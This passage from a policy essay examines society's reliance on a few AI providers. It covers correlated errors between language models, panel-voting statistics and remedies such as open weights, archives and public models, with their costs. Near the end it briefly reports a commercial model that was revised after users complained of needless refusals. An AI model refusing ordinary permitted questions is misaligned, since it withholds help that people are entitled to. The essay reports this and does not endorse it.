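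Two providers may not be independent of each other. When IBM developed its personal computer, it wanted a second supplier for the processor, so Intel licensed AMD to make the same chip. AMD could have kept IBM supplied if Intel's factory had burned down, but a flaw in Intel's design would have been in AMD's chips too.

### What ties providers together

| Tie | Example | What can fail together |
|---|---|---|
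| Training data | Many developers use Common Crawl's copies of web pages | Facts that the pages get wrong or leave out |
| Methods | Tests that don't penalise wrong answers reward guessing | Confident guesses about obscure subjects |
| Other models' output | DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's replies | The first model's errors, and sometimes its refusals |
| Owners | Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic | Funding |
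| Clouds | Google rents computers to OpenAI and Anthropic | Service during an outage |
| Jurisdiction | China's AI services answer to one regulator | Answers that a government wants withheld |

A connection between two AI providers matters only for the failures it can pass on. Google's stake in Anthropic doesn't put Gemini's errors into Claude, but if Google ran short of money, Anthropic could lose an investor and a supplier of computing power at the same time. Models from a Swiss and a Chinese developer with no owner, cloud provider or government in common could still give the same wrong date because they were trained on the same web page.

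AI companies can move to another cloud or find another investor, but they may find it harder to escape the effects of similar training data. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied why models give such similar replies to open-ended requests. They used about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich, to teach a model to follow instructions after its main training on text. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still most often compared it to a river. A single example could strengthen a metaphor the model already tended to use, but an unlikely one had to be repeated five to seven times before the model adopted it. The study tested metaphors rather than facts, and on only one small model, but the result suggests that companies starting from similar text may not get very different models by varying only the later training.

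### Two models and one false claim

Suppose two models judge a list of false claims, such as "the bridge opened in 1913". The first accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term "false agreement" for cases where both accept the same false claim. Its rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

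The first term is the rate if the errors are independent. The second is the excess caused by their correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The second term follows from the definition of correlation. If we score an error as 1 and a correct judgment as 0, the standard deviation of a model's score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and *ρ* is the excess divided by the product of the two models' standard deviations.

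If each model accepts 10 per cent of the false claims, they agree on 1 per cent when their errors are independent. When *ρ* is 0.3, they agree on 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 per cent. For a list of 1,000 false claims, this gives:

| | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accept the claim | 10 | 37 | 100 |
| Only one accepts it | 180 | 126 | 0 |
| Neither accepts it | 810 | 837 | 900 |

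At *ρ* = 0.3, someone who asked both models and checked every disagreement would catch 63 of the first model's 100 errors. They would have to check 126 claims and would take the other 37 errors as confirmed.

Making models more accurate can reduce false agreement as much as making them more independent. Halving *ρ*, the correlation between the two models' errors, to 0.15 would lower the rate of false agreement from 3.7 to about 2.4 per cent, while halving both models' error rates would lower it to 1.7 per cent.

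### How often models share errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five collections of claims. They relied mainly on probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a claim as true. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (average *ρ* = 0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But false agreement was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent, and with a second kind of probe it was slightly higher, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

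The correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a modest fall in *ρ* reduces it very little. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so brand is a poor guide to choosing a second opinion. On average, comparing two models exposed only about 40 per cent of the more accurate one's errors. These figures describe what the probes detected, not the text a user would read, although errors in the models' text answers were about as correlated.

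Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Auditors give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. This could help with subjects for which auditors have no stored source, but it misses consistent errors. If the bridge opened in 1931, two models that said it opened before 1920 and denied that it opened later would still pass the test.

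When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement warns a user who compares them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, which leaves the user without that warning. They tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second benchmark, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

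Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. But better models are wrong less often, so they don't necessarily mislead people together more often. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual errors, found that GPT-5's errors were fewer and more distinct than those of weaker models. Still, when two strong models are both wrong, a user is less likely to see them disagree.

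One pair of models in Kim's data, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who had bought both for a second opinion would have received almost the same opinion from each.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight model configurations on 2,925 factual questions. At least one configuration was wrong on 1,489 of them, but all eight were wrong on only ten. Comparing all eight would have revealed a disagreement on 99 per cent of the questions that any of them got wrong. Those ten were mostly about people's education, awards and offices, where a strong association led every model to the wrong answer.

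Models may share more errors where their training data have gaps. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined names that models made up while writing programs in the language Rust. Of the invented module names, 55 per cent came from more than one model, compared with 25 per cent of the other invented names. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data are a likely reason. If that is right, a second chatbot is a weaker check on obscure subjects than on well-covered ones.

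### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asks how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average vote is (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times the variance of one vote. With *m* independent votes, it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

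*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine models with *ρ* = 0.44 are worth 9/4.52, or about two votes. A tenth would add only 0.025 of a vote, and the total could never exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3, however many models were added at the same correlation. The effective number of providers used earlier for market shares doesn't reflect this, because nine equally popular chatbots count as nine however similar their errors are.

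Kohli tested nine models from seven developers. The correlation of 0.44 comes from a task in which the models chose the better of two replies. On three tests of drawing conclusions from short texts, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39, and the nine models together were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one of these tests, the models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Ten human annotators would have been worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tests.

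Other panels have had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight models are equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) gives a figure of 2.6 for 21 model configurations that labelled products. Studies disagree about whether adding a model from a different family helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, but Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and the models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. All these tasks require judgment more than recall, so the figures are only a rough guide to how independent models' answers are on factual questions.

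An average correlation also can't reveal how often every model fails on the same question. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B |
| 2 | B | A and C |
| 3 | C | B and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | None |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong, each pair of models shares one error, and the correlation between any two models is zero. But in the first case, all the models get the same question wrong, so switching models doesn't help with it. Chen (2026) therefore counted such questions directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted.

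The question format made a large difference. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, all the models got the same ten questions wrong (12.7 per cent). With many models and four options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably make a group of providers look safer than it is.

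Chen also gives a simple model of why adding providers soon stops helping. Suppose that a share *π* of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each model errs independently with probability *a*. The share of questions that all *m* models get wrong is then

*π* + (1 − *π*)*a*ᵐ

If *π* is 5 per cent and *a* is 10 per cent, one model fails on 14.5 per cent of questions, two fail together on 6 per cent, and three fail together on 5.1 per cent. The second provider brings most of the benefit, and adding more cannot lower the figure below 5 per cent.

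When several models get a question wrong, their wrong answers may differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. On one of the six, all four calculated an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. Asking one model repeatedly can be a much weaker check than comparing different models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding examined hard science questions to which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts. That answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those questions.

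### Hard questions or shared mistakes

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that models can miss the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others, as two students who have never met would in an exam. The paper reanalyses data from the 2025 study that Nikhil Garg worked on with Kim, adjusting for each question's difficulty. With this adjustment, much of the excess correlation disappears, and for some pairs of models it becomes slightly negative.

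Adjusting for question difficulty can hide the correlation between models' errors, because the analysis infers that a question is hard from the number of models that miss it. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed uncorrelated, since any question all the models missed counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

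Kohli has some independent evidence of how hard each item was for humans, because a hundred people had answered it and their disagreement indicates its difficulty. On one test, the nine models' majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent. Difficulty for humans explained at most 14 per cent of this gap, and at most about a third of the gap on any of the three tests.

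When two chatbots give the same wrong year, the reason makes no difference to the person who asked, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for another provider. A new model will probably make the same mistake if the question is hard for any machine, but one trained on the town's records could get it right if the existing models all learned from one faulty web page.

Premise 4 is therefore partly true. Models share errors far more often than they would by chance, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal those shared errors. But most measured correlations are well below 1, so a second provider still exposes many errors. Outages coincide much less often than errors do, and one company's bankruptcy need not affect its rivals.

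### Models that train on one another's text

Several providers might also keep later models from getting worse. If one company's output filled the web, its next model would learn largely from its own text, as in the experiments on model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models would hold up better. They took identical copies of a small model with 125 million parameters and divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. They then repeated three steps for ten rounds:

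1. Each model trained on its share of the text.
2. Each model wrote new text of the same length.
3. The researchers pooled and shuffled the new text and divided it equally among the models for the next round.

After each round, they measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

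A single model did best on average over the first three rounds, because it had all the text. Its perplexity then rose quickly, and over all ten rounds the group of four did best. The group of 16 started badly, since each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved in later rounds. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds. It was also higher for a larger model with 350 million parameters, where a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Adding 10 per cent of the original text back in each round narrowed the differences but left the pattern much the same.

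Hodel and West's explanation is that a model can learn little from its own output, which mostly repeats what it already contains, while another model's output may include something it has lost.

The largest models today have thousands of times as many parameters as the models in this experiment, and nobody has run it at that scale. The experiment also measured perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, not whether it gets facts right. More importantly, each model in the experiment started with different text, whereas real companies collect many of the same pages and keep the text they collected earlier. So the result is better evidence for training models on different texts than for having more companies.

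### One aggregator or several

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a similar feedback loop mathematically. In the model, everyone starts with a rough estimate of some quantity, and the best combined estimate is the simple average of these. People then repeatedly revise their estimates towards those of others they listen to. If they listen mostly to their own group, the society may settle on a worse estimate than the simple average.

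An AI aggregator now joins them. At time *t* it takes a weighted average of people's current estimates, *m*(*t*), and updates its own output, *a*(*t*), by the rule

*a*(*t* + 1) = *r* · *a*(*t*) + (1 − *r*) · *m*(*t*)

where *r* is between 0 and 1, and a lower *r* means faster updating. People give the aggregator's output some weight when they next revise their estimates. If it updates too fast, no range of training weights reliably improves learning across different plausible societies, because the aggregator keeps learning from opinions that it has just influenced.

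The theorem about several aggregators concerns two groups and two topics, such as a fishing village that knows about fish stocks and a farming village that knows about soil. Each topic has a local aggregator that learns only from the village that knows the subject, and that village relies on it more than the other does. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that these local aggregators bring people closer to the truth on both topics than they would get without any aggregator. Replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, so giving the fishers more weight improves its answers about fish but worsens its answers about soil.

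Much of this result follows from the assumptions. The local aggregators learn from the right people by design. The global one can't change its weights with the topic, whereas a real chatbot with retrieval can use a fisheries database for one question and a soil survey for the next. The paper leaves the case of several global aggregators to future research, although that is closest to today's market. The theorem supports adding specialist services, such as one run by a medical library, but offers little support for adding a fourth general chatbot.

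### Policies that could add independence

Governments can influence how much providers depend on one another, but a policy that adds competitors doesn't always add independent ones. In September 2025 an American court, which had earlier ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app and ordered it to share part of its search index with qualified competitors. The ban makes it easier for phone makers to offer another company's assistant. The shared index may help new companies start, but if they come to depend on it, a page missing from Google's index could be missing from all their answers. A competition authority concerned with independence would worry more about a takeover of a company with its own index or corpus than about a merger of two brands that use the same model.

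Public models can add independence if they learn from text that commercial models lack. For example, the Dutch government has funded GPT-NL, a model trained from scratch on text that its developers have permission to use. America.gov added a public provider but no new model. A public provider doesn't need to make a profit, but a government can cut its budget or interfere with its answers. The provider would need legal protection like that of some public broadcasters, and people would still need private and foreign providers in case that protection failed.

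Cost is a serious objection to public models, though less so for modest ones. Most national governments could afford the roughly $14 million it takes to rent chips to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Staff, failed experiments and the servers to answer a whole country's questions would cost much more. Governments could save money by running an existing open model instead, but the public service would then share that model's errors.

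Portability makes it easier to leave a provider. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch to a competitor, and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. Similar rules for chatbots could cover saved conversations and the examples customers use to tune models. Portability reduces what people lose when one provider fails, and it costs little compared with training a model, but it doesn't make two models' errors less correlated.

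Large customers can also buy from more than one provider. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models seven months later, the department still had contracts with the other three.

A customer who wants protection against errors too should test the candidates together. Suppose a library's current model accepts 10 per cent of false claims. One candidate for a second model accepts only 5 per cent, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the current model's. Another accepts 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for false agreement, the current model would share errors with the first candidate on 3.8 per cent of false claims and with the second on 1.9 per cent. The less accurate candidate is therefore the better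 second opinion, though it would be a worse choice on its own.

Hodel and West propose that governments first require more disclosure about training data and methods, then monitor how similar models are, and finally subsidise specialised models that use less common data. They compare this with the federal tax exemption for American credit unions, which helps preserve different kinds of financial institution. Measuring similarity is relatively easy because many benchmarks already test many models on the same questions.

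More providers would duplicate a great deal of work. Each company collects much of the same text, pays for its own training and has to find and correct the same errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that reliance on one system need not be a disaster, because its operators can improve it, for instance by combining several models. A correction to a single shared system reaches everyone at once, but so does a bad instruction, which is a reason to accept some duplication. Kohli's formula suggests a limit to how much, since a tenth provider similar to the first nine adds almost no protection against shared errors, though it could still help during an outage.

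Competition could also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer safety precautions, and finds that additional teams can increase the danger. This is a strong objection to subsidising another company to build the most powerful model. It applies much less to a public model that is a year or two behind and answers questions about law, history or medicine, because it puts little pressure on the leaders to hurry. Developers could also reduce the pressure by agreeing on common safety tests, but if they agreed on which questions to refuse, users would get the same refusals from every provider.

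## The remedies compared on the same threats

Open weights, deposit and the use of several providers protect against different events, so a fair comparison has to test them against the same threats. A remedy prevents a loss if people can get the answer without interruption, reveals a loss if somebody learns that an answer has gone wrong, and repairs a loss if people get the answer back after a gap. The table includes a fourth remedy, maintaining public reference works such as Wikipedia, which means supporting the people who write them as well as maintaining the text.

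| Threat | Open weights | Deposit | Several providers | Upkeep of reference works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | Prevents the loss only for people who already run a model | Does nothing, because opening an archive takes weeks | Prevents it, unless the providers share a data centre | Prevents it for published facts, though looking them up takes longer |
| Insolvency | Repairs it within days if somebody has spare machines | Repairs it slowly, if the contract covers what only that company held | Prevents it for general questions, but not for tuned models or stored chats | Prevents it for published facts, but not for unpublished results |
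| Withdrawal from a country | Prevents it where people already hold copies and can run them | Repairs it slowly, if a library there has a copy it may open | Prevents it if another provider stays | Prevents it for published facts |
| Accidental distortion | Does nothing by itself, because every copy has the same error | Reveals it, because the sources show which answer is right | Reveals errors that the providers don't share | Reveals it, and helps repair it when editors correct a page that chatbots use |
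| Deliberate distortion | Prevents later changes to private copies, but not distortion already in the weights | Reveals it, if a library records dated answers | Reveals it, unless the same order or planted text reaches them all | Reveals it to readers who check, unless somebody has altered the article too |
| Censorship by one state | Prevents it for people with a copy, unless the weights themselves withhold the answer | Reveals what is missing, if the archive is abroad | Prevents it if people can reach a foreign provider | Prevents it if people can reach the site |
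| Shock to many firms | Repairs it if somebody can still pay for machines | Repairs it slowly, if the archive's money comes from elsewhere | Does nothing if every provider fails | Prevents it for published facts, while donations last |

The entries for deposit assume that a librarian can tell what the deposit contains. Baker and colleagues describe a large IT company that closed a research laboratory and had its projects copied to tape and sent to another. Few people knew about the tapes. By the time researchers wanted some of the data, nobody knew what was on each tape, and there was too much material to re-index. A library therefore needs to describe a corpus when it arrives, while the provider still has staff who can answer questions.

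Reference works are vulnerable too. Repressive governments have sent volunteer Wikipedia editors to penal colonies, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Editors can also strike. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* reports that more than 1,000 signed a pledge of solidarity with dismissed staff and their union, and that some proposed a strike that would end nearly all editing except the repair of the worst vandalism. Anyone may copy Wikipedia, so its existing articles would survive a strike or a ban, but they would gradually go out of date.

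The last row of the table is the most speculative, because no such shock has hit the AI companies yet. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's commitments to buy computing from cloud companies came to an estimated $665 billion (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $518 billion of commitments that it largely could not cancel. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's total at roughly $800 billion. If demand for AI fell sharply, both companies would still owe most of this money, and their cloud suppliers would have two very large customers who might not pay.

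Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks close to insolvency. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and expected to use up $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. On those forecasts, it would run out towards the end of 2027 if it raised nothing more. It can probably raise more in normal times, but investors might refuse during a shock.

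An archive or a public model would outlast such a shock only if its money came from a source the shock didn't affect. Rosenthal and colleagues list varied funding among the kinds of diversity a preservation system needs, and note that most systems are diverse at only a few levels because diversity costs more. An AI archive that depended on fees from AI companies would lose its income just as its deposits became useful.

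### Three providers or five

The formula for several replicas, from research on digital storage, can also be applied to providers. All the inputs in this example are invented. Each provider fails once in ten years on average (MV), and replacing it takes three months (MRV). A total loss happens when every provider is out of action at once. With *r* providers, the mean time to a total loss is

MV · (α·MV/MRV)^(*r*−1)

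where α is 1 if providers fail independently and lower if one failure brings on another. Ten years is forty times three months, so three independent providers last 10 × 40², or 16,000 years. When α is 0.1, the 40 becomes a 4.

| Providers | α | Mean time to total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16,000 years |
| 3 | 0.1 | 160 years |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2,560 years |

Five providers with linked failures do about six times worse than three independent ones. A government that paid for two more such providers would regain only part of the protection lost because their failures are linked.

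So far the example assumes that people notice a failure at once. Suppose instead that the first provider starts giving distorted answers and nobody notices for a year. With α at 0.1, each of the other two providers goes wrong after one year on average instead of ten, so the chance that it does so within that year is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent. The chance that both do is about 40 per cent (0.63²). If auditors found the first fault within a month, the chance for each would fall to 8 per cent.

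Large AI providers are too new for anyone to know how often they fail, so these years are not a forecast. The results are also very sensitive to the inputs. If a recession halved each provider's average life to five years, all the results for three providers would fall to an eighth, and the 160 years would become 20. The formula also counts first failures as if only one provider could fail first. Any of the three could, so first failures happen three times as often, and correcting this alone cuts 16,000 years to about 5,300.

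"Total loss" is also a poor measure of harm. Greenan and colleagues propose instead estimating how many bytes a storage system will lose per terabyte over a realistic period, such as ten years. The equivalent for providers would be the measure of fragility used earlier, taken over the next ten years, but nobody has the data to calculate it. The example is still useful for comparing options under the same assumptions. It shows that links between providers can undo most of the benefit of having several, and that slow detection can undo much of the rest.

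### What the remedies cost

Storage is by far the cheapest item. The prepared training text for Apertus, the Swiss public model, took up about 63 terabytes (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). At $23 per terabyte a month, a common list price for cloud storage, one copy would cost about $17,000 a year and five copies about $87,000. Audits add to the bill because storage companies typically charge for data they send out. A set of weights takes up less space, and the earlier estimate for keeping one large model for thirty years was about $10,000.

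Training a public model costs more, but only once per model. The main run for the largest Apertus model took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours, or more than $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. The Swiss AI Initiative puts the computing for Apertus and its related scientific models at over 10 million chip-hours, or over $20 million at the same price. Neither figure includes staff costs.

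A public institution may also have to share its machines. The Apertus team used a national supercomputer that also runs climate and weather simulations. Coles and colleagues report that when the team's programs checked whether website owners had opted out of AI training, the traffic looked so much like an attack that outside internet companies raised the alarm. If those companies had blocked the supercomputing centre's addresses, other scientists would have lost access to services they needed.

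According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive commercial training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That figure excludes most of the research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments. A public developer can avoid many of those experiments by learning from published results, which is one reason a model some way behind the leaders costs so much less.

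Serving a country is a large yearly expense. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show $7.5 billion in "cost of revenue", the cost of delivering its services. Divided among the 900 million weekly users in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), that is about $8 per user a year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on running its models from August to December 2025, a yearly rate of about $11 per user. 龙 gives the company's cost of revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $3.5 billion, which implies a yearly rate of about $16 per user.

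At that rate, a service used by everyone in a country of 10 million people would cost $80 million to $160 million a year. This estimate is rough. OpenAI's costs include work for businesses, which makes the figure per chatbot user too high, but a small public service would lack OpenAI's scale and might pay more for each answer.

The Wikimedia Foundation spent nearly $180 million in 2023–24 supporting an encyclopedia for the whole world, about the same as the upper estimate for one medium-sized country's chatbot. But volunteers write the articles, so the budget greatly understates what it would cost to replace their work.

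| Remedy | Main cost | Who would pay | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $80–160 million a year to serve 10 million people | The developer pays for training, and whoever runs the model pays for machines | The developer, or a government that restricts publication |
| Deposit | $87,000 a year for five copies of a corpus, plus staff | Libraries, or providers if the law requires them to | Providers that claim trade secrets, rights holders, legislators |
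| Several providers | At least $12 million to train a public model of Apertus's size | Customers and investors, or taxpayers for a public provider | Dominant companies that make exclusive deals, or a parliament that cuts the budget |
| Upkeep of reference works | Nearly $180 million a year for the Wikimedia Foundation | Donors, and companies that buy bulk access | Governments that block the site or jail editors |

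Public money can also make a country more dependent on one company. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the government of Malta announced that every citizen who completes a short course on AI will get ChatGPT Plus free for a year. About 574,000 people are eligible, and their subscriptions would cost around $130 million at list price, according to Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026). Nobody has disclosed what Malta is paying. At $8 to $16 per user, serving everyone eligible would cost OpenAI only $5 million to $9 million, though subscribers probably use the service more than the average person.

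Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the AI company Pleias, compares Malta's deal to the free credits that cloud companies use to attract customers, who then find it hard to leave. Malta has not said who will pay in the second year. Emerging Europe reports that Estonia began its own programme for schools by talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it at least considered a second supplier. A subsidy that residents could spend with any provider would protect independence better than one tied to a single brand.

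The simplest new source of money for reference works is the companies that use them. Wikimedia already charges Google and Meta, among others, for heavy use of its articles and slows down some of the programs that copy them, according to The New York Times. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski, 2026) proposes a broader collective investment in Wikimedia, which would give the investors a collective claim on what it produces. Fees from AI companies are useful, but they tie an encyclopedia's income to the firms whose failure it is supposed to protect people from.

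### How the remedies depend on one another

Auditors who compare several providers' answers will miss the errors the providers share, and can't tell from the comparison which answer is right, so they also need deposited sources. Those deposits depend on people continuing to write, because an archive of last year's web doesn't contain the result of this year's election.

An open-weight model can serve as a stopgap until a failed provider is replaced. In the invented example, three providers with α at 0.1 lasted 160 years on average. If a public body could start an open model within one week instead of waiting three months for a replacement, the same formula would give about 27,000 years, ten times as long as with two additional providers. If the original three were independent rather than linked, adding two more would help more than the quick replacement. The stopgap would also be an older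 or weaker model, so it would replace the lost provider for only some questions.

Such a service already exists on a small scale. Public AI offered Apertus to the public using 115,000 chip-hours spread over 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to its *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That would run about thirteen chips for a year, which is too little to replace ChatGPT, but it shows that several institutions can share the work. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus on its own systems to translate sensitive documents. A news site in Basel runs it to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. Both could keep using it if every commercial provider left Switzerland. The developers say they are not trying to compete with the leading private models, which is reasonable for a reserve.

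The remedies can also undermine each other. If every provider looks facts up in Wikipedia, maintaining Wikipedia better makes all their answers more accurate, but an error in an article also reaches all of them. Auditors should therefore check answers against court records, local archives and other sources that the providers don't all rely on.

### The case for doing little

Someone could accept every threat in the table and still argue that competition and existing libraries are enough protection. Users complain about faults, and companies that want their money respond. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its Fable and Mythos models in September 2026 after complaints about cost and needless refusals. The revision required no action by a regulator or archive, and the company said its safeguards would intervene 85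 per cent less often in medical and biological questions.

Most outages are short, many people already use a second chatbot, and a rival or a buyer usually takes over when a company fails. A newcomer can copy much of what the leaders learned at a fraction of the cost. Libraries still have the books. Public remedies also have drawbacks. Published weights can help attackers, and each deposited copy is another target for thieves. The Maltese deal shows that a subsidy may strengthen a company that already has too little competition.

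Visits to Wikipedia fell 23 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Similarweb figures cited by Henner, who doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and blames a generational shift instead. If Henner is right, restricting chatbots wouldn't bring the readers back, and the future of reference works looks less secure. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) itself considers the fall in page views and referrals a lasting change.

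The case is strong for short outages and for the ordinary insolvency of one company, and nearly as strong when a company leaves a country where its rivals still operate. People notice these events, and someone else can profit by helping them.

Customer pressure doesn't correct distortion that users can't see. Anthropic's customers complained about refusals because a refusal is obvious. Nobody cancels a subscription over a wrong date that looks right, and a company loses no customers over a mistake its rivals also make. Libraries can supply the evidence of such errors, but only if somebody compares their records with the AI's answers, and no library currently has that job.

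Competition also fails when one state can give orders to every provider it allows to operate. They may still compete on price and speed, but none can answer questions the state forbids, and the state's own libraries may have to obey too. Copies abroad or on private machines help some people in that country, though fewer than would have asked a chatbot.

When a shock hits many firms at once, rivals can't take over because they are in trouble too. Existing libraries would still protect published knowledge, so less would be lost than the companies' importance suggests, but the libraries could not replace what only the companies held.

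Governments can reasonably wait until one of these failures does serious harm before taking expensive measures such as building a national chatbot, which they could start later with better and cheaper models. Waiting is a poor policy for deposit and audits, because a library can't go back and record the answers that chatbots gave last year.
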